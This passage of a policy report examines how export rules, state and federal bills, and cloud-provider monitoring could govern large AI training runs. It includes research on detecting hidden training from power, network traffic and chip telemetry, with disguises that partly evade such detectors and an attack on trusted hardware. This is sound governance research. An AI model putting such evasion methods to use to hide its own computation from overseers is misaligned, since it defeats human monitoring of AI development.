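| Malaysian company in Johor; 100 H100s for a Malaysian bank | No | Yes |
| American company in Johor; 1,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | Yes | No, with reports |
| Indonesian company in Jakarta; 1,000 H100s for a Chinese developer | Yes | Yes |

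BIS also wants to discourage governments from tolerating evasion. It says countries that do so could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export-control system. BIS could also add the people and companies involved to the Entity List. A Malaysian regulator may therefore have a reason to check on data centers' customers even if Malaysian law doesn't require it.

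### Were the earlier rentals lawful?

Whether earlier rentals were legal matters to operators because a violation of the older rules could lead to penalties even if the operator gets a licence now. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements on this question contestable.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes BIS's position since 2009 that such rentals were outside its rules. That position is an operator's obvious defence. An operator could have read the advisory opinions, hired a lawyer and reasonably concluded that it was free to rent to a Chinese company.

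But the May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the 2023 licence as applying to chips that are "for" entities headquartered in restricted countries. If an operator ordered a whole cluster only because a Chinese company had already agreed to rent all of it for several years, BIS could use that wording to argue that the chips were for the Chinese company from the start. The operator would answer that it owned the machines, controlled access to them and could rent them to someone else if the customer stopped paying.

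The answer could depend on the rental arrangement. An operator that rented spare chips to a Chinese customer by the hour has a strong defence. A shell company has a weaker one if its only tenant is a Chinese company that paid for the chips, chose them and sent its own engineers to run them, because that arrangement looks much like a purchase by the tenant.

The rule itself weakens the case for penalising operators. In it, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which implies that the existing controls did not already cover ordinary rentals. BIS also gives current operators time to apply for a licence, which suggests it did not believe that all of them had been breaking the law. The argument for penalties is therefore strongest where there is evidence of concealment or of a disguised purchase.

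### Should the United States restrict rentals at all?

The security argument for restricting rentals is that a rented chip does the same calculations as one the customer owns. A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips in Osaka and copy the finished files to Shanghai. BIS argues that such access could support models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. If the United States has good reasons to keep the chips out of China, it is difficult to see why it should let a Chinese company use them remotely. The estimate of 670,000 rented H100s, though rough, suggests that these rentals were substantial.

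Some supporters of export controls, including Egan and Heim, opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. In their view, rentals earn money for American companies, give the United States some knowledge of what Chinese developers are doing, and give it influence over them, since a provider can switch off a rented chip.

That argument is weaker for the rentals that journalists found than for those Egan and Heim had in mind. Indosat is an Indonesian company, and before November 2026 the US government had no general power to make it identify INF Tech, report the contract or end the service. The ability to switch off a chip is of little use to the US government if only the operator has it and the operator has no reason to use it. The remote access rule gives the government that power, at least over large rentals. BIS could now license a rental on condition that the operator reports its size,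 restricts its purpose and ends it when told to.

The rule's effect therefore depends largely on whether BIS grants licences. If BIS approves some with strict conditions, the rule could work roughly as Egan and Heim hoped, but if it refuses nearly all, the effect is close to the ban they opposed. The January policy on H200s makes a complete refusal harder to justify, because it would be strange for BIS to let a Chinese company install these chips in Shanghai but never let it rent the same chips in Japan, where they are easier to take back.

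A ban could also push customers who can no longer rent Nvidia chips towards other sources of computing, including Chinese chipmakers. If those chipmakers already sell every advanced chip they can make, they can't quickly replace the lost rentals, though assured demand would help them pay for expansion.

Smuggling is a more immediate alternative. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is public trade data. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China, because China classifies imports by where they were made and Taiwan classifies exports by where it ships them. The servers entering China through Malaysia and Indonesia average around $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers cost.

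The price is better evidence than the 75-fold gap because, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, the gap also includes legal general-purpose servers. Neither is enough to determine exactly which chips the servers contained. Still, if the estimate is even roughly right, smuggled chips may give China as much computing power as rented ones. An H100 draws about 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million of them. The same power would run fewer Blackwell chips, which each use more power but also do more computation.

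Supporters and opponents of cloud controls can both cite this evidence. If smuggling is easy, closing the rental market may send more buyers to smugglers, and the United States would lose sight of computing that it could have monitored. But smuggling is also the reason for the five-country licence, which covers both countries in this trade data. The two parts of the rule therefore support each other to some extent, because a company that can neither rent in Malaysia nor get smuggled chips through Malaysia has fewer options.

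Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, and that it can generally rent from an American cloud company too. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to move their work to American data centers. This may make them easier to monitor than if they used data centers in Indonesia, since American investigators can go to an American court for the records. It also leaves a serious gap in efforts to deny them computing power, which RASA would let BIS close.

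## What duties have states and reformers proposed for the operators of large computing clusters?

Federal law still doesn't require most American cloud companies to identify their customers. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required some of them to do so, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill dealt mainly with AI developers, but one section applied to anyone who operated a large computing cluster. Unlike the federal proposal of January 2024, that section would have covered only very large customers, whether American or foreign.

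### SB 1047's rules for cluster operators

The bill defines a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, has a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, and is connected by data center networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Both speed thresholds match those in Biden's executive order. Machines linked only through other machines still count as part of the same cluster.

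The bill doesn't specify the bit length of the operations, so the threshold is about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits but only about 50,500 at 8 bits. The lower number fits the words "theoretical maximum" better, so an operator with 70,000 H100s would have been unwise to assume that the bill didn't apply.

An operator's duties begin when a customer uses enough computing to train a "covered model", one whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations and costs more than $100 million at average cloud prices. At 40 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours on an H100. A customer renting all of a 101,000-chip cluster would reach that total in 29 days, while one renting 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months. The bill doesn't specify the period over which a customer's use is added up.

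Those 70 million hours cost more than $100 million only if an H100 rents for more than about $1.42 an hour. At half that price, a customer could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the checks applied. The dollar condition therefore raises the effective threshold as computing gets cheaper. A state agency would have updated the number of operations every year, but the dollar amount would have changed only with inflation.

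A model also counts as covered if a developer makes it by fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. An operator can't easily tell whether a customer is fine-tuning or training from scratch, so a cautious operator would probably have started its checks at the lower, fine-tuning threshold.

The operator would have needed written procedures to:

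- record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model;
- log the IP addresses the customer connects from and the time of each visit;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer is using to train or run models.

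In its analysis, a California Assembly committee called these "know your customer" requirements, though the initial identity check was fairly light, and a shell company might well have passed it. The check didn't extend to beneficial owners, and the operator could accept a company's corporate contact details instead of a named person's. The bill expressly required the operator to validate the information only when a customer repeatedly used this much computing.

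The operator wouldn't have had to report the customer to anyone or turn it away, even if the customer said it was about to train a covered model. The bill also doesn't specify when the operator should use its ability to shut a customer down. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against someone who violated the law, but no official could simply have ordered an operator to cut off a customer.

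Legislators narrowed the operator section before passing the bill. Under the July version, as summarised by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), operators would have had to ask whether a customer intended to deploy a covered model. The final bill instead requires them to ask about training, which is closer to what the computing threshold measures. It also drops a separate section on operators' pricing.

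An operator that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones, and no more than $10 million in total for related violations. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.05 percent of what a covered customer would typically spend. A hyperscaler would probably have complied to protect its reputation, but the fine alone would have given it little reason to risk losing such a customer.

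The checks would have missed companies that train on their own clusters. They would also have missed anyone who rented through a reseller, because the bill doesn't require the operator to look beyond its direct customer.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 for reasons that had little to do with cluster operators. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions the companies that provide computing power only once, when describing the bill. Newsom mainly objected to regulating models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill did not account for whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting.

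That objection also counts against the operator section, since the same threshold triggers it. But an operator could hardly apply the test Newsom preferred, because it usually doesn't know whether a hospital or a games company will use the finished model. If lawmakers want checks at the data center, they probably have to rely on some measure of size, even if they regulate developers by risk.

Newsom signed a successor to SB 1047, SB 53, one year after the veto. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, with the heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The law keeps SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster but drops the duties on private cluster operators. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it also places its safety and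 incident-reporting duties on large developers. Google has duties under both laws because it trains models, and it would have none if it only rented out chips.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duties on developers | Yes | Yes, mostly about transparency | Yes, mostly about transparency |
| Customer checks by cluster operators | Yes | No | No |
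| Ability to shut down a customer's resources | Yes | No | No |

No other state appears to have enacted customer checks for cluster operators since, so state regulators still rely on what developers tell them.

### Federal attempts to override state law

SB 1047 would not have applied where federal law overrode it. Congress has considered a much broader override several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (Congress Docket, 2025), a House bill from September 2025, would temporarily block certain state laws that restrict AI "models and systems". House committees received the bill, but there is no sign that they have acted on it. The federal framework in the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Sen. Blackburn) puts a duty of care on AI developers, and its full title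 includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute.

These efforts would override no existing operator duties, but they could discourage states from adopting any. Their effect would depend largely on the wording. An override limited to AI models might not affect a law that makes data centers record their customers' names, since such a law doesn't obviously restrict a model, but an override of all state regulation of AI development probably would affect it.

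A state law that copied the federal remote access rule to keep out Chinese customers would be harder to defend in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. SB 1047 treated Chinese and American customers the same, which would have made this challenge harder.

### A federal register of data centers

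U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties proposed a national register in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it died in committee.

One proposal would have required owners of data centers capable of 10²⁰ operations per second to report them to a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Owners would have had to give only the location and their name, which is less than Biden's order had required. The requirement would have covered clusters that companies kept for their own use.

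The office could not have refused to register a data center or ordered it to close. An owner who failed to report could have been fined up to $1 million a day, far more than under California's penalties, even though the duty was much simpler.

The same bill would have required a different group of companies, chip sellers and IaaS providers, to check their foreign customers. They would have had to collect each customer's name, IP address, location of use and beneficial owners, and to report customers who might threaten national security. Like the January 2024 proposal, these checks had no computing threshold, and they did not cover American customers, however many chips they rented.

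Bernie Sanders proposed a more intrusive register in March 2026, in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would mainly stop construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes new safety, labour and environmental laws. Meanwhile, the Energy Department would publish a detailed quarterly report on each AI data center and could use inspections and subpoenas to check the data, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

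Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* identifies an AI data center by physical features. The site must have more than 20 megawatts of power and either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts for a single rack. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would use about 20 kilowatts. A 20-megawatt site could run at most 16,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of the number that would bring a site into Romney's register. An inspector can check power and cooling without knowing what the chips are doing, but the test could also cover a scientific supercomputer.

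Some advocates of international controls propose a much lower threshold. A draft treaty on superintelligence would require clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100 chips to be housed in monitored facilities. Two eight-chip H100 servers would reach that limit, so monitoring would have to cover university departments and small companies as well as giant data centers.

### Bills that would let the government refuse

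Romney's bill would have let the government block the release of finished models. A developer that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to test it for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and submit the results. The new office could then have taken up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited its release if the developer hadn't done enough about those risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

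A developer could have asked for a second review and then appealed to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. All three stages together could have taken about nine months, during which competitors might have overtaken the model. The review covered only access to the model outside the developer's custody, so the company could have trained it and used it internally without the office's approval, and the data center would have kept operating as before.

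Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) also concentrates on developers. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models above 10²⁶ operations and fine a developer at least $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. The bill puts no direct duty on cluster operators. However, according to Congress Docket, the department would have to send Congress recommendations within 360 days, covering licensing and the monitoring of hardware and computing resources.

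Outside Congress, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a complete model bill in April 2024 that would require permits for the most dangerous AI systems. The group called the bill "sweeping model legislation" in its announcement, which thezvi's *RTFB* (2024) reproduces. Such permits again apply to the AI model, and whether they also bind the data center's operator depends on how the law defines the activity that needs a permit.

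#### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest of these bills in September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The systems would need federal approval before release (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

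The sponsors' summary does not mention cluster operators, and neither the charter nor the pause clearly applies to a company that only rents out chips. A cloud company that sells access to another developer's model might need a charter, because it is selling advanced AI.

Operators could also face criminal liability. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill forbids anyone to "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with one of six listed warning signs, and it penalizes reckless as well as deliberate violations. One warning sign is the ability to automate AI research. A prosecutor might argue that a cloud company possesses a model stored on its servers, or that it funds one by investing in the developer with computing credits. The possession argument seems weak if the customer controls the model's files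 and the provider can't read them, but the funding argument is stronger.

The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, so a careful provider would want to know a great deal about its largest customers. It would have to decide for itself what to ask, because the sponsors' summary describes no customer checks. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress.

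| Proposal | Trigger | What the company files | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, operator section | Customer uses enough computing to train a covered model | Nothing routinely; records on request | Nobody |
| Romney bill, data centers | 10²⁰ operations per second | Location and owner | Nobody |
| Romney bill, models | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Notice and test results | The new Commerce office |
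| Sanders moratorium bill | More than 20 megawatts, plus dense racks or liquid cooling | Data for quarterly federal reports | No case-by-case approval; construction stops until Congress acts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Applications for a charter and for approval of the model | The new AI department |

### A register or a licence?

A register like Romney's would cost very little, since the owner files two facts and a small office can keep the list. The government also wouldn't learn much from it, because a site with 101,000 H100s draws at least 126 megawatts before cooling, so the local utility already knows about it. The government would learn considerably more, for a modest extra cost, if owners also had to report each site's computing power and largest tenants and update the entry when either changed.

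Even a basic register would help with enforcement, because hiding a large cluster would become an offence in itself. Investigators could prove that a cluster was unregistered without knowing what its chips were computing, whereas they would need evidence from inside the company to prove that someone had used it for a dangerous training run.

But a government that learned of such a run from a register would still need another law to stop it. A licence provides that power if the official who grants it has something useful to judge. For a new data center, the official could reasonably examine security, ownership and the operator's planned customer checks, but would learn little from them about what a customer will train there two years later. Romney's review avoids this difficulty only because it takes place after the model is finished.

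Delay can also be expensive. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving 101,000 H100s idle for a 90-day review would cost about $436 million. The government could avoid most of that cost by reviewing the site during construction. A separate licence for each training run would be harder to schedule without delay, because developers often change their plans and the chips would already be installed.

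The bills differ a lot in how much discretion they give regulators. The office in Romney's bill could consider only a short list of risks, would have to use a standard scoring method, and would have to give the developer an explanation and a chance to appeal. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act leaves much more to rules that its new department would write later, and its pause has no fixed end date. If Congress failed to fund the department, or the Senate were slow to confirm its leaders, the pause would continue whether or not the models were dangerous.

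For data centers, a fuller register and a narrow power to suspend individual customers would probably be more useful than a licence for the building. SB 1047 had several of the necessary parts, including customer records, a working shutdown mechanism and enforcement through the courts. It would also have needed regular reports to the state, so that officials knew when to ask for the records, and a rule on when an operator had to use the shutdown.

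## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's AI work?

The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would require providers to report some AI training, and the remote access rule exempts recommender systems. Both depend on a provider being able to learn what its customer is doing with the chips. The US-China Business Council, a trade group, objected in its *Comment on BIS IaaS KYC Rules* (2024) that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads, for privacy and security reasons. Tan writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) that providers generally say they don't monitor workloads but are technically able to.

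The disagreement is partly about what "workload" means. A computing job has contents, such as code, data and a model, and outward signs, such as the number of chips it occupies and the electricity it uses. Providers normally can't inspect the contents, but they have or could collect information about most of the outward signs. *Governing Through the Cloud* gave the first systematic account of this in 2024, using providers' privacy policies and interviews with six providers. The table adapts its findings to three kinds of supply.

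| Information | Virtual machines | Dedicated bare-metal cluster | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and payment | Has it | Has it | Has the tenant's, but not its customers' |
| Chips, hours and location | Has it | Has it | Knows the location; may not know the chips |
| Traffic between machines | Some collect it | Some collect it | Usually no access, since the tenant runs its own network |
| Power | Some collect it for each machine | Some collect it for each machine | Has the total for the tenant's space |
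| Activity inside the chip | Could collect it; some do | Difficult | No access |
| Code, data and model | Barred by contract and design | Barred by contract and design | No access |

With virtual machines, the provider runs a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system that divides up the physical server. With bare metal, the customer gets whole servers and installs all the software, though the provider still controls the network. A customer training a very large model will usually want a dedicated cluster. If it also chooses bare metal, the provider will know less about its chips than about those of a small customer using virtual machines.

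Account and billing records cover most of what a provider needs to know for the remote access rule. To meet a duty to report training, a provider needs information listed further down the table.

### Accounts, chips and hours

Account records include names, payment details, IP addresses, device identifiers and language settings. Customers can fake much of this, but they can hardly fake the number of chips or hours they use, because the provider allocates the hardware. The provider also knows where its chips are, but it must infer the user's location from an IP address, which a virtual private network can hide.

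Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. A chatbot constantly exchanges messages with its users, while a large training run needs little contact with the internet. If 10,000 connected chips work for weeks with almost no outside traffic, the customer is probably training a model, though it could also be running a scientific simulation or generating text for later training.

### Estimating the size of a training run

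Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40 percent utilisation:

10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × (100 × 86,400) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations

With 30,000 chips, the total is about 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's revoked executive order and California's SB 53. The provider knows some of the inputs to this calculation and has to guess the others.

| Input | What the provider knows |
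|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Known from billing |
| Rental period | Known from billing |
| Peak speed at each bit length | Known from the manufacturer |
| Bit length the customer uses | A guess without measurements inside the chip |
| Utilisation | A guess without measurements |
| Share of the work that went into one model | A guess, unless the customer discloses it |

At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, Epoch AI's range, the 30,000 chips would perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the provider couldn't tell from the bill whether the customer had crossed 10²⁶. Bit length matters even more, because the chips run twice as fast at 8 bits and 15,000 would be enough to cross the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have already trained large language models at 8 bits.

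The customer may also have run several jobs, so *Governing Through the Cloud* treats the customer's total computing as an upper limit on any one job. The provider can still use that limit to rule customers out. In 100 days, 10,000 H100s working at 16 bits can perform at most 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations. At 8 bits the limit is 1.7 × 10²⁶, so the provider would need to know the bit length before it could rule this customer out.

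A provider can improve the estimate with performance counters, which record activity inside the chip, but it has to choose the right ones. The "GPU utilisation" figure in Nvidia's standard monitoring software can mislead because it measures only the share of time the chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy all day while performing far fewer operations than its maximum.

Published estimates can also be wrong. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes around 60,000 H100s at 34 percent utilisation. With the same assumptions, the H100's advertised 16-bit speed gives about 38,000, so the paper's figure appears too high.

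If a customer divides its work among several providers, none of them can calculate the total computing used. Three providers that each rented out 10,000 H100s for 100 days would each calculate 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations, though together they had supplied enough for 10²⁶. The customer wouldn't need to connect the three clusters, because it could partly train a model on one and move the files to the next. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that evasion would take more than ten providers, since each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last, but this wouldn't apply to a developer aiming just over the threshold. The paper also recommends that providers track how fast a customer is using computing, which would draw attention to a large cluster before the total became large.

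### Traffic between machines

The chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, and the provider's network switches carry that traffic. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used this traffic to reconstruct training jobs on a production platform. The platform's engineers knew which machines each tenant rented, but not how many jobs the tenant was running or how it had set them up. Several of the researchers work for Huawei Cloud.

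Their system, LLMPrism, uses the time, size, source and destination of each transfer, without reading its contents. It works in three steps:

1. It groups chips that communicate with each other, since chips in different jobs don't. Switches can't detect traffic inside a single server, so the system fills those gaps with the provider's map of the hardware.
2. It works out how the customer has divided the model and the data among the chips. Chips that hold successive parts of a model send each other transfers of a constant size. Chips that hold copies of the same part exchange larger, more varied bursts.
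3. It finds the end of each training step, when the copies exchange updates, and builds a timeline for every chip.

The system used one minute of traffic to identify 19 training jobs running on 2,880 chips, and Jiang and colleagues confirmed the jobs with the tenants. It determined how the work was split among the chips with 100 percent accuracy in five jobs on 1,024 chips. Its timeline for another 1,024-chip job was within 0.3 percent of the job's own logs.

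The system built by Jiang and colleagues is good evidence that a provider can learn a lot about large training jobs without touching the customer's software. But they built it to find slow network links, and they checked it on internal tenants, who had no reason to hide anything. They didn't test whether it could tell training a model from serving one.

### Power

Electricity use can give a colocation operator some idea of what kind of work a tenant is doing. A study of cloud power use, quoted on the web page *training vs inference*, found that training could change a site's power draw by up to 37.5 percent of its provisioned capacity within two seconds. For inference the figure was at most 9 percent, and demand rose and fell with the time of day. Training causes larger swings because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. An operator could smooth these swings with batteries.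 A building with many tenants would also mix their patterns, so the operator would need a separate meter for each tenant.

An operator can't reliably estimate the amount of computing from power if it doesn't know which chips are in use. At 1.25 kilowatts each, 10,000 H100s need 12.5 megawatts. The same power would run about 7,000 B200s, which together can do around 60 percent more computing. Servers can also draw less than their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which an AI server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts, 18 percent below its rating.

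Much finer measurements are possible at the chip itself. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle chip. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, a step that depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

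Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training in three of the four cases. In the fourth, which mixed a light form of fine-tuning with ordinary inference, it detected only 48 to 88 percent. Adding a rule based on the drop in power raised that rate to at least 98 percent.

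The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. For a training run that would otherwise take 10,000 H100s 100 days, the same slowdown would add roughly $19 million to $108 million to the cost, at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. That would deter many companies but perhaps not a government.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a different method, tested on the same type of chip. The inspector records the current while the chip does the work its operator has declared, then flags any current that looks different, so the method requires no examples of cheating. In a day of tests with a small language model, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

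The weak point is the original recording. If the inspector leaves out a type of legitimate work, the system usually raises constant alarms, which make the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the system can learn to accept training and later fail to flag it.

Each experiment used a single chip and a probe that someone has to install. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a provider would have to combine readings from many chips. Neither experiment tested this.

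### Counters inside the chip

Nvidia chips already report their power, temperature, memory use and similar readings, so a provider may not need to add a probe. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and it also worked on chip models that were not in its training data.

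Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. They expect defenders to keep an advantage because training a model on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it, and a customer can spread that energy use out but can't avoid it.

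A tenant on a virtual machine doesn't control the host's software, so the provider can collect trustworthy readings from the chip's counters. A bare-metal customer runs its own operating system and might be able to falsify the readings, as could a developer that owns its chips. Rahman and Tajdari's method would therefore need hardware that protects the counters and signs each reading. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) tries to avoid relying on such hardware by measuring how quickly the chip and its memory respond. These measurements correlate with how hard the chip is working but are less direct evidence of training.

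| Experiment | Signal | Separates training from serving? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Traffic at network switches | Not tested | No customer was trying to hide |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | Yes, with 97% accuracy | Needs physical access |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | Yes; found all 188 hidden episodes | Can fail silently if the first recording is corrupt |
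| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own readings | Yes, with 98.2% accuracy | Needs readings that nobody can falsify |

### From a classifier to a report

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed workload classification that resists evasion as an unsolved problem. The newer experiments show progress, but a classifier that is 98 percent accurate could still produce mostly false reports. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a false-positive rate of about 3 percent. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, of whom 20 are secretly training models. If the same error rates applied to judgments about whole customers, the provider would flag almost all of the 20, along with about 30 innocent ones. Watching each customer for longer would help, unless an unusual but legitimate job kept causing the same mistake.

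*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends using classifiers only as part of a wider check. The provider would verify the identity of anyone renting a cluster large enough for frontier training, ask what the cluster was for, and compare the answer with the cluster's behaviour. It would investigate mismatches before reporting them. This seems the most practical approach, because the provider only has to test one specific claim rather than identify every possible kind of work.

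*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their technical designs converge. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many answers and then learns from the best ones, so much of the training run consists of inference. None of these experiments set out to distinguish recommender systems from language models, which a provider would need to do to apply the exemption in the remote access rule.

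### Confidential computing

In an ordinary rental, the provider promises not to look at customers' data without permission, except to keep the service running or when the law compels it. Confidential computing adds a technical barrier by keeping the customer's code and data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the provider's software can't read. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it has loaded.

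Confidential computing hides the contents of a customer's work but not its scale. The provider still knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, and can still measure power use and the timing and size of network transfers. LLMPrism needs only the timing and size of those transfers and a map of the hardware, so a similar system might work on confidential jobs.

The protection isn't yet available everywhere. Ansari found that Google sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer the same protection to customers who use Gemini through an API. Amazon's equivalent service, Bedrock, doesn't offer it either. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured training and inference on one server with eight B200s. It didn't measure the transfers between servers that a frontier training run depends on, which it describes as structurally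 harder.

Outsiders also have difficulty judging how secure the protection is. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct how Nvidia's version works because the design is proprietary and very complex. Physical access is a particular concern because TEE.fail, an attack cited in *PAL*M* (2026), breaks trusted execution environments with a device attached to the memory connection. A cloud provider has the servers in its own building, so the customer still has to trust it not to use this attack.

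### Proving a fact without revealing the work

A customer could also use attestation to prove to its provider or a regulator, for instance, that it had run a required safety test. The other party would learn the result without receiving the model. PAL*M applies this idea to training. It computes a running fingerprint of the dataset as the developer processes it, so the developer can later prove certain properties of the data and the training.

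*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a cheaper way to check fine-tuning, which doesn't require a trusted environment on every AI chip. During the run, the provider saves intermediate states and hands over a fingerprint of each, so it can't change them afterwards. The checker later picks some sections of the run, and a protected processor recomputes them and returns only the verdict. The method is meant to let clients check their provider, but a regulator could check a developer in much the same way. The chance of catching falsified work depends on how many sections are checked. If 1 percent of the sections were falsified, checking 100 at random would catch it about 63 percent of the time.

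Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust special hardware. They let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. Auditors can then ask further questions about both. But training is far harder to prove than a single answer from a model, because it is much longer and each step depends on the one before. Researchers are still trying to get beyond small examples.

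All these methods prove that something happened, but a reporting threshold often requires proof that a customer did not train a model above a certain size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips issue receipts for every job. The developer would use these receipts to show that none of the jobs was part of a larger training run, and that together they accounted for the data center's full capacity.

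Running at full capacity for 100 days, the 30,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at 16-bit precision. If the customer had receipts for 10²⁶ operations of harmless work, the remaining 1.6 × 10²⁶ would in theory be enough for a prohibited run. The verifier would have to either accept that real jobs rarely exceed about 50 percent utilisation, which reduces the unexplained part to 2.8 × 10²⁵, or require proof of when the chips were idle or waiting. The hardware for such receipts is still in early design, and receipts from one provider's chips would not rule out a training run on another's.

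## How do cloud and data-center companies screen customers in practice?

No general federal rule requires American cloud companies to screen customers, so what they check depends mostly on sanctions and export law, their own contracts, and their interest in being paid. Their published terms show which checks they may make, but not how often they make them.

### From sign-up to a large order

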